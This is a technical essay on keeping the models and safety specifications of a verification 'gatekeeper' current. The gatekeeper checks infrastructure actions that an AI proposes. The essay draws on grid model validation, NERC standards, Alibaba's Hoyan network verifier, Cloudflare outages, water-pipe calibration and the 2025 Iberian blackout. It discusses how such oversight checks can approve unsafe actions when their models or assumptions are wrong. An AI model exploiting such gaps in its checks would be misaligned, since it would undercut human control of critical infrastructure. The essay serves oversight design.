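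Suppose a planner accepts any model whose damping is within two percentage points of the recording. The revised model passes at all three stages. But this tolerance is dangerous when damping is near zero. A model with +1 per cent damping would pass even if the real damping were −1 per cent, in which case the real oscillation would grow. A gatekeeper that uses models accepted by this test should therefore approve an action only if the predicted damping exceeds two per cent. Any error the test tolerates has to be covered by a safety margin in the specification or a wider set of models in the proof.

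ERCOT's published numerical target for its state estimator, described in the previous section, applies to steady flows. On a line with an emergency rating of 300 MW, a model that missed a 25 MW oscillation entirely would still meet the target.

### How often plant models fail

The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA) has compared many plant models with recordings. By 2014 it had phasor measurement units (PMUs) at 15 power plants, covering about 70 generators and more than 20,000 MW. Silverstein and colleagues report that, in BPA's experience, 60 to 70 per cent of plant owners' models did not accurately predict how the plants behaved in real disturbances. BPA found particular problems in the models of stabilisers and governors, and in assumptions about automatic generation control.

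If 30 to 40 per cent of models are accurate and errors are independent, a study that depends on three plants has only about a 3 to 6 per cent chance of having all three models right. This is a rough guide at best, because the paper does not define "accurately" numerically, the plants were all in one region, many of the errors may not have affected safety, and the experience is more than a decade old. Even so, anyone building a gatekeeper should assume that an untested plant model is probably wrong in some respect.

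### Calibration and its trap

When a model fails, engineers often calibrate it by adjusting its parameters until the simulation fits the recording. Huang, Yang and Kosterev (2008) did this with an extended Kalman filter, treating uncertain parameters as additional unknowns. At each moment, the filter predicts the next measurement, compares it with the recording, and shifts each parameter according to the size of the error and the parameter's influence on the prediction. Another tool, from the Electric Power Research Institute, takes upper and lower bounds on each parameter from the user, then runs repeated simulations to find the best fit.

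A model can fit a field recording well even if its parameters are wrong, because different combinations of parameter values can produce the same curve. Suppose a grid loses 1,000 MW of generation and its frequency settles 0.10 Hz low. Two models could fit the frequency recording exactly but divide the 1,000 MW adjustment differently. In model A, generators make up 900 MW by raising their output, and motors make up 100 MW by slowing down and drawing less power. In model B, generators make up 700 MW and motors 300 MW.

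If the same loss occurs when half of the responsive generators are off, model A predicts a response of 450 + 100 = 550 MW for every 0.10 Hz of frequency drop, and model B predicts 350 + 300 = 650 MW. Frequency settles about 0.18 Hz low in A and 0.15 Hz low in B. If the specification allows a drop of up to 0.17 Hz, a gatekeeper would reject the operating plan using model A and approve it using model B. A recording of the generators' own output in the original event would have shown which model was right.

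Powertech's engineers also reproduced the growing oscillations of the 1996 blackout, but without modelling motors. Instead, they increased the share of load that draws constant power whatever the voltage. They regarded load behaviour and generator voltage controls as the critical factors and the DC line as secondary. They also found that adjusting stabilisers at three plants in southern California would remove the instability.

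BPA's engineers concluded from their own model that additional capacitors at several sites could have prevented the outage. In Powertech's simulations, a capacitor at one of those sites, John Day, improved damping only from −3.2 to −2.7 per cent, so the oscillations would still have grown. The two sets of capacitors differed, and both remedies might have worked. But a planner with only one of these models would have had different priorities depending on which model it was.

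Kosterev and colleagues replied that Powertech had chosen its loads to create negative damping, without regard to what customers were using. They also objected that Powertech had changed a control setting on the DC line from 5 to 9 degrees to imitate the line's behaviour, with no physical basis. I find this criticism persuasive as a rule for calibration, because a parameter tied to a real setting is more likely to stay accurate in the next event. It applies less clearly to the loads, because BPA was estimating those too.

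Loads remain the hardest part to predict. NASPI, an industry group that promotes the use of PMUs, published slides by Kosterev as *System Model Validation* (2013). In them, he wrote that load models could reproduce past events accurately but could predict future responses "only in principle, and not in detail".

The best protection is to test a calibrated model on events that were not used to calibrate it. BPA built its model of the Columbia nuclear plant from four disturbances and later checked and recalibrated it with ten more. If several sets of parameters still fit every recording, a gatekeeper can keep them all in *M*, the set of models its proof covers, and approve only actions that are safe in every one. In the frequency example, it would reject the plan. This caution reduces usable capacity. After 1996, inadequate modelling of the DC line led to a 150 MW reduction in western operators'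 operating limits for the following summer.

### The North American rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In Order No. 901 of 2023, FERC directed NERC to require better data and models for inverter-based resources, after a series of disturbances in which such plants cut their output or disconnected. The order called for registered plants to have recording equipment, planners to check plant models against the recordings, and system models to include smaller solar and battery installations whose combined effect matters.

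The resulting standards include MOD-032-2 on the supply of modelling data, MOD-026-2 on plant models, and MOD-033-3 on system models. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) covers all three. According to the power plant services company NAES, FERC approved MOD-026-2 on 19 February 2026.

NERC defines model validation much as earlier sections do, as comparing simulation results with measurements. It uses "model verification" to mean reviewing documents and settings to confirm that a model's structure and parameters represent the equipment. This is unrelated to formal verification and doesn't prove anything about safety. For example, an engineer can verify a model in NERC's sense by checking that its voltage gain matches the gain in the plant's settings file, even if the plant doesn't behave as the model predicts.

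NERC's *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (August 2025 draft of MOD-026-2) asks plant owners to document that the model's parameters match the equipment's settings, and to compare the model with a staged test or a real disturbance. One comparison must cover voltage or reactive power, and another must cover frequency or active power. The owner of a new plant must submit the results within 365 days of commercial operation and repeat the work within ten years. Where several identical synchronous units of up to 350 MVA share a site, the owner may test one unit in each ten-year period, choosing a different one each time.

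Owners must also provide an updated model within 180 days of changing hardware, software, firmware, a control mode or a setting in a way that affects the plant's dynamic response. The transmission planner, the organisation that studies future needs of the local grid, then has 90 days to accept or reject the model. If the planner rejects it, the owner has another 90 days to submit a new model or justify the rejected one. A plant could therefore run for 360 days after a firmware update before its planner received a usable model, and for 450 days if the planner took another 90 days to review it. The parties can also agree to a longer timetable. ERCOT's rule suits a gatekeeper better because owners of inverter-based plants need approval before they change such settings.

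The August draft sets no numerical threshold for how closely a model must match the measurements. It does set a minimum size for the disturbances used as tests, which is a frequency deviation of 0.04 Hz in the eastern grid, 0.08 Hz in the western and Texas grids and 0.30 Hz in Quebec. The transmission planner and its planning coordinator, which oversees planning across a wider area, jointly decide what makes a model acceptable. If they have no criteria beyond the required content and format, they need only document that fact. Two planners could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same comparison.

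At the system level, MOD-033-3 requires each planning coordinator to compare its planning model with the real grid at least once every 24 months, both in steady operation and during a local disturbance. NERC's April 2025 draft, *Steady-State and Dynamic System Model Validation*, lets the coordinator wait for the next suitable disturbance if none occurs in that time. The coordinator also writes its own guidelines for which differences are unacceptable, as it did under the first version of the standard.

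For steady operation, the coordinator may use the output of a state estimator to represent the real grid. The August draft of NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard MOD-033-3* (2025) also accepts as a "valid alternative" a process that builds planning models from the same data source as the estimator's model. This keeps the planning and operating models consistent, but any error in the shared source appears in both.

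FERC considers MOD-033-3 an improvement because it requires system models to include inverter-based resources. Slides from NERC's drafting team describe the edits as involving "no substantive changes", on the premise that owners have already validated every component model. BPA's failure rate makes that premise doubtful, at least until owners have worked through the new plant rules. That will take years, as the dates in Coyne (2026), in *Standards Update*, indicate:

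| Standard | Main duty | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| MOD-032-2 | Equipment owners and distribution companies supply modelling data | Data requirements due 1 April 2028; remaining duties 1 April 2029 |
| MOD-026-2 | Owners verify and validate plant models | In effect since 1 April 2026; planners' criteria due 1 April 2027; owners' duties 1 April 2029 |

NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2025) for MOD-033-3 gives 1 January 2030 as the date for full implementation of the standards that Order No. 901 requires. Coyne also describes a transition rule that lets owners wait until April 2029 if a plant's ten-year deadline falls between April 2026 and then. A plant whose model was last submitted in June 2016 could therefore go almost 13 years without a new submission, unless a change or a planner's request required one sooner.

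### Large disturbances

FERC's order also settled a dispute over electromagnetic transient (EMT) models, which calculate voltage and current waveforms in fine detail. Planners usually use simpler positive-sequence models, which assume that the three phases are balanced. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard* (2025) explains that these models are generally unsuitable for unbalanced faults and can miss some of the reasons inverters disconnect. MOD-026-2 therefore requires EMT models of inverter-based plants, but exempts older plants whose manufacturer no longer supports such a model.

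Six grid operators, including ERCOT and PJM, asked FERC to remove the exemption. They argued that it left transmission planners to obtain models of equipment they didn't know and couldn't access. They also feared that manufacturers would have less reason to keep supporting their models. NERC replied that owners would have to stress their plants deliberately to build a model from scratch, which could endanger the grid, and that planners could use generic models with parameters from similar plants. FERC sided with NERC, reasoning that the exemption would have a limited effect and that owners must document the lack of support.

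NERC's concern about stress tests is reasonable, but a generic model with borrowed parameters gives a gatekeeper little information about the specific plant. The gatekeeper would have to allow for a wide range of responses, including the plant disconnecting.

Even with full manufacturer support, it is hard to check a plant's model against large disturbances. In a nearby short circuit, for example, an inverter may hit its current limit, change control mode or disconnect to protect itself. Its software determines which of these happens. NERC warns that engineers cannot confidently predict this response from small staged tests. Large staged tests on a whole plant aren't feasible, and a suitable natural disturbance may never occur.

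MOD-026-2 divides the testing of a plant's models into three stages. First, the manufacturer tests a single inverter in a factory or laboratory and compares the results with the inverter's EMT model. The owner then combines models of the inverters and other equipment into a model of the whole plant, and checks it against a staged test or a recorded disturbance. Finally, the owner simulates large disturbances in the EMT model and compares the results with those of the simpler positive-sequence model. This last comparison uses no measurements of the plant, so an error shared by both models would go unnoticed.

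The rules require owners to compare models of ordinary controls with field measurements, but for protection and limiting functions they require only that owners check the settings against documents. These functions are the most likely to matter when a gatekeeper has to decide whether a grid would survive a severe fault.

Passing playback for twenty mild disturbances doesn't make a wrong limiter setting in a plant's model any less likely if none of the disturbances reached the limiter's threshold. A gatekeeper could therefore store, with each plant model, the range of voltages and frequencies in which measurements have tested it. The gatekeeper can use the fitted model within that range, but for conditions outside it, the proof should cover every response consistent with the settings and laboratory tests.

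## Keeping models of data networks and cities current

The work of keeping a model current depends largely on how much of the system its operator can read directly. Grid operators often have to infer how a solar plant will respond to a severe fault, because they can't test it. Data networks are easier to track. A router, the device that passes packets of data from one link to the next, follows a text file called a configuration, which the network's operator can copy in full at any time. City water networks are harder to track than either, because most pipes are underground and have no sensors.

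### Checking a change on three routers

Each router has a forwarding table, which lists ranges of destination addresses and the next stop for packets in each range. If an address falls in two ranges, the router uses the narrower one. Suppose links join routers A, B and C in a triangle. C serves a data centre whose addresses all begin with 10.1, and B connects to the internet. The routers send packets as follows:

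| Router | Addresses beginning 10.1.5 | Other addresses beginning 10.1 | All other addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | to C | to C | to B |
| B | to A | to C | to the internet |
| C | to the data centre | to the data centre | to B |

B's entry for 10.1.5 is left over from an old repair. It does no harm, because A passes those packets on to C.

An AI now proposes to reduce the load on the link between A and C by having A send packets for 10.1.5 to B. The verifier applies the change to a copy of the configurations, works out the new tables, and groups the addresses that the routers treat alike. Three groups cover all 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older version of internet addressing, so the verifier has only nine paths to follow, one for each group from each router. Seven end in the right place, and the other two are loops because A sends packets for 10.1.5 to B and B sends them straight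 back. Slides from the University of Washington similarly trace sets of packets through a network of four routers.

The verifier rejects the change, although the new command is correct and the fault is on a router the AI didn't propose to change. Deleting B's old entry first would make the change safe. If the new command ran first, packets would loop until the deletion took effect, so a gatekeeper has to check every intermediate state as well as the final one.

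Most large networks don't rely on fixed entries alone. Their routers exchange routes through protocols such as the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which each router tells its neighbours which addresses it can reach and each neighbour chooses among the offers. A verifier can simulate these messages until no router has anything new to send. It can also record which links each route depends on. If A learns both routes to the data centre, it can reach it whenever this condition holds:

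*AC* ∨ (*AB* ∧ *BC*)

Here *AC* means that the link between A and C works, ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The condition still holds if any one link fails, so the connection meets the N-1 rule. It does not hold if the *AC* and *AB* links both fail. This one formula replaces a separate simulation for each combination of failed links.

### When routers interpret a command differently

*Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes Hoyan, a verifier that uses such formulas to check the network connecting the data centres of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The network had hundreds of routers and roughly a thousand updates a month. Hoyan took about 12 minutes to simulate the routes and check whether packets could travel between every pair of devices with all links working, and about four hours to do so allowing for up to three link failures.

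One update was meant to change the preference number of certain static routes from 1 to 150 on hundreds of routers, which choose the route with the lowest number. On two old routers, routes learned through BGP had a preference of 30, so they would have replaced the static routes after the change. Hoyan found the two exceptions before the operators went ahead.

A configuration doesn't fully determine what a router does, because manufacturers implement the same command differently. One example is the command that removes private network numbers from a BGP route. A route lists the number of each network it has crossed, and some numbers are reserved for private use. One manufacturer's routers remove all the private numbers, while another's stop at the first public number. Given the list 64512, 200, 64513, the first router would pass on 200 and the second would pass on 200, 64513. Routers often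 choose the route with the shorter list, so the difference could change the path of traffic several networks away.

Manufacturers rarely publish these details, so Ye and colleagues had Hoyan collect the live configurations, compute the routes that should result, and compare them with the routes in the real network. They list eight differences between manufacturers that greatly affected accuracy. The most widespread, which could affect 87.5 per cent of devices, was whether a router lets through packets that match none of its filtering rules.

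The symptom of a wrong device model can appear far from the device itself. In one chain of four routers, the first attached a tag to a route, and the fourth rejected routes without that tag. The second router's manufacturer strips such tags by default, but Hoyan had modeled it as keeping them. The second router's ordinary routing table still matched the prediction, so the error seemed to lie further along the chain. Hoyan found the right router by comparing the tags as well. For another route, the third router put the tag back, so the tables matched everywhere and the error was visible only in the messages between the routers.

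Once Hoyan has narrowed a mismatch to about ten lines of configuration, an operator can usually correct the device model within tens of minutes. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of computed results that matched the actual routing tables. Before they introduced the comparison, half of the address ranges were at most 50 per cent accurate. Six months later, 95 per cent of the ranges were fully accurate. The researchers blamed the remaining errors on incomplete data from other systems.

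These figures describe configurations already in use. Ye and colleagues tested each device model in every situation that occurs in the live network, because testing every possible situation was impractical. But a gatekeeper has to judge configurations that do not exist yet. If an AI proposes a command that no router of that type has run before, the device model's perfect record on the existing network is little evidence that it will predict the result correctly. The gatekeeper could require a test on a spare router first.

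### Hoyan as the network grew

Ye and colleagues wrote that Hoyan had produced no false results in the most recent year. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) later reported 16 further differences between manufacturers. By then the network had more than 2,000 routers, and its new generation had introduced new manufacturers and features. Keeping the device model accurate therefore took continuing work, even at a company that had already invested heavily in it.

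Device models were no longer the main source of error, though. Yuan and colleagues classified the accuracy problems they found between September 2022 and March 2023:

| Source of the problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Monitoring data (missing routes, inconsistent topology, wrong traffic volumes) | 53.9% |
| Preparing the data (reading configurations, selecting input routes) | 19.2% |
| The simulation itself, including differences between manufacturers | 19.2% |
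| Unknown | 7.7% |

Differences between manufacturers made up 5.8 per cent. Some of these differences were hard to find. Hoyan once predicted far too little traffic on a link because one manufacturer's routers treated certain routes as having zero cost. Alibaba's engineers found the cause only after consulting the manufacturer.

Hoyan prepares its base model once a day and applies each proposed change to it. The Texas grid model is replaced only weekly, but even with daily updates, an afternoon check could miss a change that someone made by hand that morning. A gatekeeper could reread the affected routers' configurations just before it approves an action. This would take little effort on a data network, but a power line's impedance can't be reread in the same way.

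According to Yuan and colleagues, Hoyan helped reduce the share of network incidents caused by misconfiguration from 56 to 5 per cent. If the number of other incidents stayed the same, misconfiguration incidents would have fallen from 56 to about 2 for every 44 others. The paper doesn't give the underlying counts, and Alibaba may have improved other procedures too. In 2024, 15.6 per cent of the risks that Hoyan detected were existing errors on routers outside the planned change, like B's old entry in the triangle.

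Accurate predictions didn't prevent every mistake. An operator once specified the intended effect of a change but forgot to add that all other routes should stay the same. Hoyan verified the change, but it altered other routes, and the operators had to reverse it. Hoyan now suggests by default the condition that other routes stay the same.

### Changes released without enough checking

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic for other organisations, had two large outages in late 2025. On 18 November its network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes, and on 5 December it failed to serve 28 per cent of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* explains that both outages began after the company sent a configuration change instantly to data centres in hundreds of cities. Configuration changes could do as much damage as new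 software, but only new software had to pass several checks before it could handle traffic worldwide.

Cloudflare has since built a tool that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the network's health and reverses a change if something goes wrong. This protects against errors that no model includes, but a faulty change may still affect some customers before the tool detects the problem.

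A smaller incident shows what a verifier could add. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes how Cloudflare's automation changed the routing policy on one router in Miami. The router began passing routes from some of its peers, networks that exchange traffic with it directly, to other peers and to Cloudflare's own internet providers. Other companies' traffic then flowed through Miami, congesting links, and firewalls discarded some of it. Engineers started investigating after 15 minutes and reversed the change 10 minutes later.

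The router broke a rule that is easy to state formally: a network may announce a route learned from a peer only to its customers. A verifier could have simulated the new policy and checked every resulting announcement against this rule, but it would have caught the error only if its device model interpreted the policy as the router did. Releasing the change on a single router limited the damage but did not confine it to Cloudflare's network.

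Reversing a change can also take much longer than making it. On 20 February 2026, another change withdrew about 1,100 address ranges belonging to Cloudflare's customers, a quarter of those Cloudflare announced for them. Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that gradual release kept the rest from being withdrawn, but the incident still lasted more than six hours. A software bug had removed the settings needed to bring back about 300 of the ranges, so engineers had to restore them by hand. A gatekeeper that relies on reversing bad actions should therefore check that the old settings will still exist.

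### Inferring what happens inside water pipes

A water company has to assemble its model from several sources because it can't copy the state of its pipes from a file. The model needs the length, diameter and roughness of each pipe, the demand at each point, and the position of each valve. The company can take lengths and diameters from its records, if those are right, but it usually has to infer roughness and much of the demand from a few pressure and flow sensors. It may rely on paper records or memory for the positions of valves that crews turn by hand.

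Engineers often calculate the loss of pressure along a pipe with the Hazen–Williams formula:

*h* = 10.67 *L* (*Q* / *C*)^1.852 / *d*^4.87

Here *h* is the loss in metres of water, *L* the length and *d* the diameter in metres, *Q* the flow in cubic metres per second, and *C* a coefficient that is higher for smoother pipes. A kilometre of pipe 0.2 metres wide with *C* = 130 loses about 2.3 metres when it carries 20 litres a second.

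Engineers calibrate roughness and demand against the sensor readings. As with power plants, different values can fit the readings equally well. The formula depends on the ratio of *Q* to *C*, so a flow of 16 litres a second with *C* = 104 also gives a loss of 2.3 metres. But if firefighters draw another 30 litres a second through the pipe, the first model predicts a loss of 12.8 metres and the second predicts 16.6.

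Small measurement errors matter too. If the recorded height of a pressure sensor is wrong by one metre, an engineer might calculate a loss of 3.3 metres instead of 2.3 and conclude that *C* is 107 rather than 130. Opening a hydrant to double the flow raises the true loss to 8.5 metres. The same one-metre error then gives a *C* of 122, which is much closer to the real value because the error is smaller relative to the loss.

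An unrecorded closed valve can cause a more serious error in the model. Suppose two identical pipes of this kind supply a district that uses 40 litres a second during the day. Years ago a crew closed a valve on one of them and nobody recorded it. The model has 20 litres a second flowing through each pipe and predicts a loss of 2.3 metres, but the sensors show 8.5 because one pipe carries all the water. An engineer who trusts the valve records will conclude that both pipes are rough and lower *C* from 130 to 65, a believable value for old, corroded iron.

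The adjusted model matches the measured pressure loss at every level of demand, because halving both the flow and *C* leaves their ratio unchanged. So further pressure tests at the two ends can't reveal the mistake. Then an AI proposes to shut the open pipe for repairs at night, when demand falls to 10 litres a second. The model predicts that the other pipe will carry the water with a loss of only 2.3 metres, and the gatekeeper approves the repair. But the other pipe is already closed, so the district loses its water.

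A flow reading on each pipe would have revealed the problem before the repair. If the company can't take these readings, it can put both possible positions of each uncertain valve into *M*, the set of models that the proof covers. Twenty uncertain valves give more than a million combinations, but only 211 if the company assumes that at most two records are wrong. Hoyan similarly ignores combinations with more than a chosen number of failed links. In the example, allowing for even one wrong record would have made the gatekeeper refuse the repair until someone checked the second pipe. The guarantee would depend on the assumed limit, so the company should test that limit by inspecting a random sample of valves.

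### Records of buried pipes and cables

Even finding out where a pipe is can be hard, because many organisations own what lies under a street. England, Wales and Northern Ireland have more than 600 such owners, according to *National Underground Asset Register (NUAR)*, a page from Britain's Government Digital Service. Without a shared register, people planning to dig have to contact several of them and wait more than six days on average for the information. The law firm Travers Smith's *The new National Underground Asset Register* cites an estimate that accidental damage to buried infrastructure costs £2.4bn a year.

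NUAR combines these scattered records in a single online map, which makes them much easier to find. It became operational in December 2025 and contains more than 3 million kilometres of pipes and cables from over 350 owners. The register is still incomplete. According to The Construction Index's *NUAR marks first year with OS*, all water companies and electricity distribution companies have signed up, but only 70 per cent of local authorities have.

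GDS's *Towards a comprehensive National Underground Asset Register, integrated into the existing ecosystem* (2026) puts the register's coverage at over 80 per cent of known underground assets. That figure leaves out unrecorded pipes and doesn't measure how many mapped pipes are in the wrong place. According to *National Underground Asset Register*, an article in a surveying journal, the register's common data format lets owners report some aspects of data quality, including completeness and consistency, in the same way. But a complete record in the correct format can still show a pipe on the wrong side of the road.

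Planned regulations will require owners to enter specified information and keep it up to date. In its consultation *National Underground Asset Register tranche 1* (2025), the government expects at least two rounds of regulations. In the meantime, access is by invitation only, according to Geovation's *NUAR explained* (2026). GDS proposes to widen access by April 2028, so that owners could use the register for most of their business as well as for safe digging. It also plans software connections, which a gatekeeper would need, and will first let developers try them on synthetic data. These trials can show that the software works without revealing errors in the real records.

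The register is mainly a map for people who dig. A gatekeeper for a water network could use it to check where a pipe runs, but would still need the water company's own information to know whether water can flow through the pipe.

### Grid, data network and city compared

| | Grid | Data network | City water and buried assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read directly | Voltages and flows at meters; many switch positions | Configurations, routing tables, traffic counts | Pressure and flow at a few sensors |
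| Inferred | Conditions between meters; behaviour of loads; plant responses to large faults | How each manufacturer's software interprets commands | Roughness, leakage, much of the demand, some valve positions |
| Speed of change | Seconds for flows and switches; days to years for equipment | Seconds for routes; daily for configurations | Hours for demand; any time for valves; years for roughness |
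| Who holds the records | Equipment owners, who report to the grid operator | Usually one operator; manufacturers know the device software | Hundreds of owners; a shared map exists in parts of the UK |

A city digital twin may combine models of water, electricity, roads and buildings. A single accuracy figure for the whole twin would be of little use to a gatekeeper, because the twin could place every building to within a few centimetres and still have a valve in the wrong position. Live data can also make a twin look more accurate than it is. A twin that receives readings from every pressure sensor can display the right pressure at those points even if its valve records are wrong.

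A better test is to hide some of the readings and see whether the twin can predict them. The operator can also test the twin during planned work. If a crew will close a valve on Tuesday, the operator can save the twin's predicted pressures on Monday and compare them with the measurements afterwards. Alibaba's engineers make this kind of comparison with Hoyan after some changes, but they often treat the simulation as correct and look for faults in new routers.

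Combining the models also creates links between them that no single owner may have responsibility for updating. Suppose a water company relies on two pumping stations that draw power from different substations, so that one station can keep working if a substation fails. The grid operator then moves both stations to the same substation during maintenance. The water company's pipe records and the grid model are both still correct, but a single electrical fault could now stop both stations. A gatekeeper for the city would miss this unless the grid operator had to report the change to whoever maintains the link between the two models.

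## Keeping the safety specification current

A gatekeeper with an accurate model can still approve a dangerous action if its specification is out of date. A specification for infrastructure usually starts from a harm to avoid, such as an uncontrolled blackout. Operators can't directly measure how close the grid is to one, so they set limits on quantities they can measure, such as voltage, frequency and line loading. These limits prevent the harm only if certain assumptions hold, for example that power plants stay connected while the voltage is within its limit.

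Engineers therefore rely on the claim

*L* ∧ *A* → ¬*H*

where *L* means that the operating limits hold, *A* that the assumptions hold, and *H* that the harm occurs. The arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". A gatekeeper that checks only the limits proves *L*. If *A* becomes false, its proofs of *L* can remain correct for years while the harm becomes more likely. An assumption about equipment can also go into the world model, and an error there is a case of missing behaviour, like those in the 1996 simulation.

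### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

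Voltage on a high-voltage grid depends on the balance of reactive power. A lightly loaded line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage unless something absorbs it. Generators can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid. Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage.

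The Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) gives these plants' power factors as 0.98 to 1. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for the review. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars, the unit of reactive power, for every megawatt it generates. If plants operating this way cut their output by 500 MW, the grid loses about 100 megavars of absorption, and the voltage rises even though nothing has broken.

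Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, describes how this happened. By 12:32 voltages on the 400 kV network had settled below 420 kV. Large renewable plants then reduced their output by about 500 MW, and voltages began to climb. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of overvoltage, which cut off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and almost immediately 928 MW more disconnected in several other provinces. Each loss reduced the network's absorption of reactive power and pushed voltages higher. Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, and their last connection to France disconnected at 12:33:24.

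Automatic defence systems disconnected customers as specified but could not stop the blackout. Their designers had mainly prepared for falling frequency. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage, and EPRI suggests that the defence systems may have made the overvoltage worse.

### How much margin the voltage limit left

Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, while Portugal allowed up to 420 kV. According to the trade site Digital Substation, the Spanish limit came from a 1998 operating procedure, and the harmonised European range is 380 to 420 kV. Spanish rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. At its legal maximum, the grid was therefore at most 5 kV below the voltage at which generators could legally disconnect.

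EPRI found that voltages on the day sometimes rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, or 0.5 kV per second. At that speed, the margins would last as follows:

| Operating limit | Generator may disconnect above | Margin | Time until the margin is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 435 kV | 435 kV | 0 kV | None |
| 435 kV | 440 kV | 5 kV | 10 seconds |
| 420 kV | 435 kV | 15 kV | 30 seconds |
| 420 kV | 440 kV | 20 kV | 40 seconds |

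The lower limit is clearly better, but 40 seconds is still very little time for a person to notice the problem, choose a reactor and connect it.

It isn't clear how long Spain's grid was allowed to stay at 435 kV. EPRI reports that the Spanish regulator, CNMC, interpreted the rules as allowing it continuously. ENTSO-E writes that such values may occur "on occasion", and Power Magazine describes 435 kV as a limit for transient conditions. An experienced operator might manage with this ambiguity, but a formal specification has to state a duration. A gatekeeper that allowed 435 kV all day would approve very different actions from one that allowed it for five minutes.

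### Approving an unsafe state

Suppose an AI proposes to reconnect several lines to damp an oscillation. The gatekeeper predicts that voltages will rise from 416 to 428 kV, and to 433 kV if any one plant then fails. Both values are below the 435 kV limit, so the action passes the voltage and N-1 checks and the gatekeeper releases it.

Later a plant fails, and the voltage reaches 433 kV as predicted. But several other plants have protection relays set to 430 kV. These plants disconnect, the voltage passes 435 kV, and plants allowed to disconnect at that level under the rules do so too. The proof was correct about the effect of losing one plant, but it assumed that the others would stay connected.

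A 420 kV limit would have made the gatekeeper reject this action. On the real day, however, voltages were below 420 kV just before the final rise began. A gatekeeper that checked the state at 12:32 against either limit would have accepted it. According to Digital Substation, the grid operators' own calculations that morning had also found the system N-1 secure. The investigations identified several assumptions that these checks left out:

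- *Plants stay connected while the voltage is acceptable.* Many protection settings diverged from the rules or from what the grid needed, and some plants disconnected without any time delay. Digital Substation reports at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements.
- *Conventional plants absorb the reactive power they should.* EPRI explains that Spain judged a plant's service adequate if 75 per cent of its five-minute readings in each hour complied. A plant could therefore fail for 15 minutes of every hour and still pass. Several large generators did not reach even 75 per cent.
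- *Operators can connect reactors in time.* About 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. Staff had to switch the rest by hand, and had disconnected some of it earlier because the oscillations had pulled voltages down.
- *The voltage on the 400 kV network shows what plants experience.* Many renewable plants connect through transformers and measure the voltage on the lower side.

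The last assumption can fail even if everyone's settings are correct. Suppose a transformer delivers 235 kV on its lower-voltage side when the higher-voltage side is at 400 kV. If the higher-voltage side rises to 418 kV before the transformer adjusts, the lower-voltage side reaches about 246 kV, above Spain's 245 kV limit for that network. EPRI notes that automatic adjustment typically starts only after 10 to 60 seconds. It considers a fast rise like this the most likely reason for the disconnection near Granada, where the 400 kV side was still within its limits.

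### Why the dispute over blame matters less to a gatekeeper

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that the disconnections that triggered the incident were incorrect and that conventional plants had not met their obligations to control voltage. Luis Rouco of Comillas Pontifical University argued in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (2026) that the cause was instead a lack of conventional plants with dynamic voltage control in the south and centre of Spain. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, because Endesa and Iberdrola also commissioned Rouco's analysis and Red Eléctrica was responsible for deciding how many such plants had to run.

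Both explanations could be partly right, since the plants that were running may not have performed as required and too few of them may have been running. ENTSO-E's panel found a combination of causes and stated that its report did not assign liability. A gatekeeper has to predict what plants will do, so it should use their measured performance even where the rules require better.

Before the blackout, Red Eléctrica also saw that it needed more voltage control. Its *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) reports that, after the second oscillation, staff decided to start a gas-fired plant in Andalusia. The plant needed an hour and a half to start, but the blackout came about ten minutes after the decision. A gatekeeper should therefore count only the reserves that can respond within the time available.

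### Measuring the distance to collapse

Rouco and two colleagues estimated how much generation southern Spain could have lost before voltages became uncontrollable. They reconstructed the state of the grid at 12:30, then simulated the gradual disconnection of renewable plants in Extremadura and Andalusia. The margin at the Carmona substation was 1,268 MW. According to ENTSO-E, the first two disconnections totaled 1,082 MW, and the third brought the total to 2,010 MW. Plants that reduced their output just before the disconnections had probably already used up part of the margin.

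The researchers then repeated the calculation with the power plants that ran on 30 April, when five gas-fired units were operating in Andalusia. The margin rose to 2,758 MW. When they instead reversed the line and reactor switching done between 12:00 and 12:30, it rose to 2,964 MW. These results depend on a reconstructed state and on assumptions about how plants respond, and Rouco describes the underlying report as preliminary. But the final report's simulations are consistent with these findings. Power Magazine reports that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, while more inertia, the stored energy of heavy rotating machines, would not have prevented the loss of synchronism.

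A better specification could require the grid to survive the loss of, say, 2,500 MW in one region without further disconnections. By Rouco's figures, the state at 12:30 would have failed this test, and the two alternatives would have passed. The specification would constrain both the grid's present voltage and how close the grid is to collapse.

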